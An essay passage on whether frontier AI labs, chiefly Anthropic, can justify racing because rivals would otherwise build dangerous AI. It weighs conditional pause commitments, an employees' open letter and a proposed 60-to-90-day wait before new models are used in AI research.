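Anthropic's general answer is that it is safer than its competitors. After Coxon resigned, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said the company doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. If he is right, Anthropic could have strong safeguards and learn more than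 any replacement would, and still not have adequate methods in time.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build frontier AI because you think you can do it more safely than others. But Soares is confident that anyone who builds it for that reason also has a greater duty to change the circumstances that force the race.

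### If every lab reasons this way

Each leading lab can say, perhaps correctly, that holding back alone would achieve little. If they all act on that, they all race. The earlier example of the four labs applies to danger as well as learning. When one lab holds back, its customers and investors can move to the other three, so danger arrives only slightly later. If all four held back, it could arrive much later, so the claim that the harm would have come anyway can be false for the group even when it is true for each lab.

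Anthropic's policy tries to deal with this through conditional promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If the company has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay its work as needed to contain catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it promises to delay until its own safeguards are as good.

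Neither promise covers a close race with one careless rival, the situation Anthropic says it is worried about. The promise about a lead will rarely apply if American labs are only a few months apart. The promise about rivals' safeguards requires evidence that labs often keep private, so several labs could make it in good faith and all end up waiting for each other. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but doesn't say which.

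Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have spurred others to solve the collective problem. Karnofsky thinks that in today's politics, a company that paused alone would look deluded and alarmist, and some companies not far behind would see an opportunity rather than a warning. He also thinks the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. That gives a lab a reason to stay ahead even if it learns nothing its rivals wouldn't, but only if it does propose the draw.

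In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Of the 1,134 signatories listed on 28 July, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so some leaders at Anthropic's rivals also wanted to be able to slow down. But signing a letter requires very little of a company, and this one asked for tools rather than an immediate slowdown.

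An agreement would change the counterfactual, because no rival would be ready to take a lab's place. Suppose all the leading labs waited six months before training their next models, while keeping their current ones in use. Dangerous capabilities would arrive about six months later, and so would findings that need the next models. The safety margin would stay about the same if adequate safety methods depended on those findings, but would grow by about six months if they depended on research that current models allow. A lab that waited alone would hardly change when dangerous capabilities arrived, and would delay only its own findings.

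The approximation assumes that nobody outside the agreement catches up and that research during the wait doesn't make up the lost time. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His September 2026 plan instead called for democratic governments and companies to control the pace together, while the United States sought an agreement on AI safety with China and kept its restrictions on chip exports.

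In November Amodei proposed a more specific rule, under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. He compared the rule to "a control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version on its own. Amodei had written in the earlier essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would add only about four months.

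Even a short wait would weaken the racing argument if the law imposed it on every frontier company, because careful companies would not fall behind careless ones by waiting. The legal requirement matters if Karnofsky is right that some companies would treat another's pause as an opportunity, since a voluntary agreement would not stop them. Anthropic's 14-day wait can't stop them either, but other companies and lawmakers can use it to judge how burdensome such a rule would be.

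Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have so far been poorly received outside Anthropic. A lab that says it races only because others do could still publish the exact terms on which it would slow down, including which rivals would have to join, how it would check on them, and how long it would wait. If those rivals agreed and the lab kept racing, it could no longer blame them for its decision.
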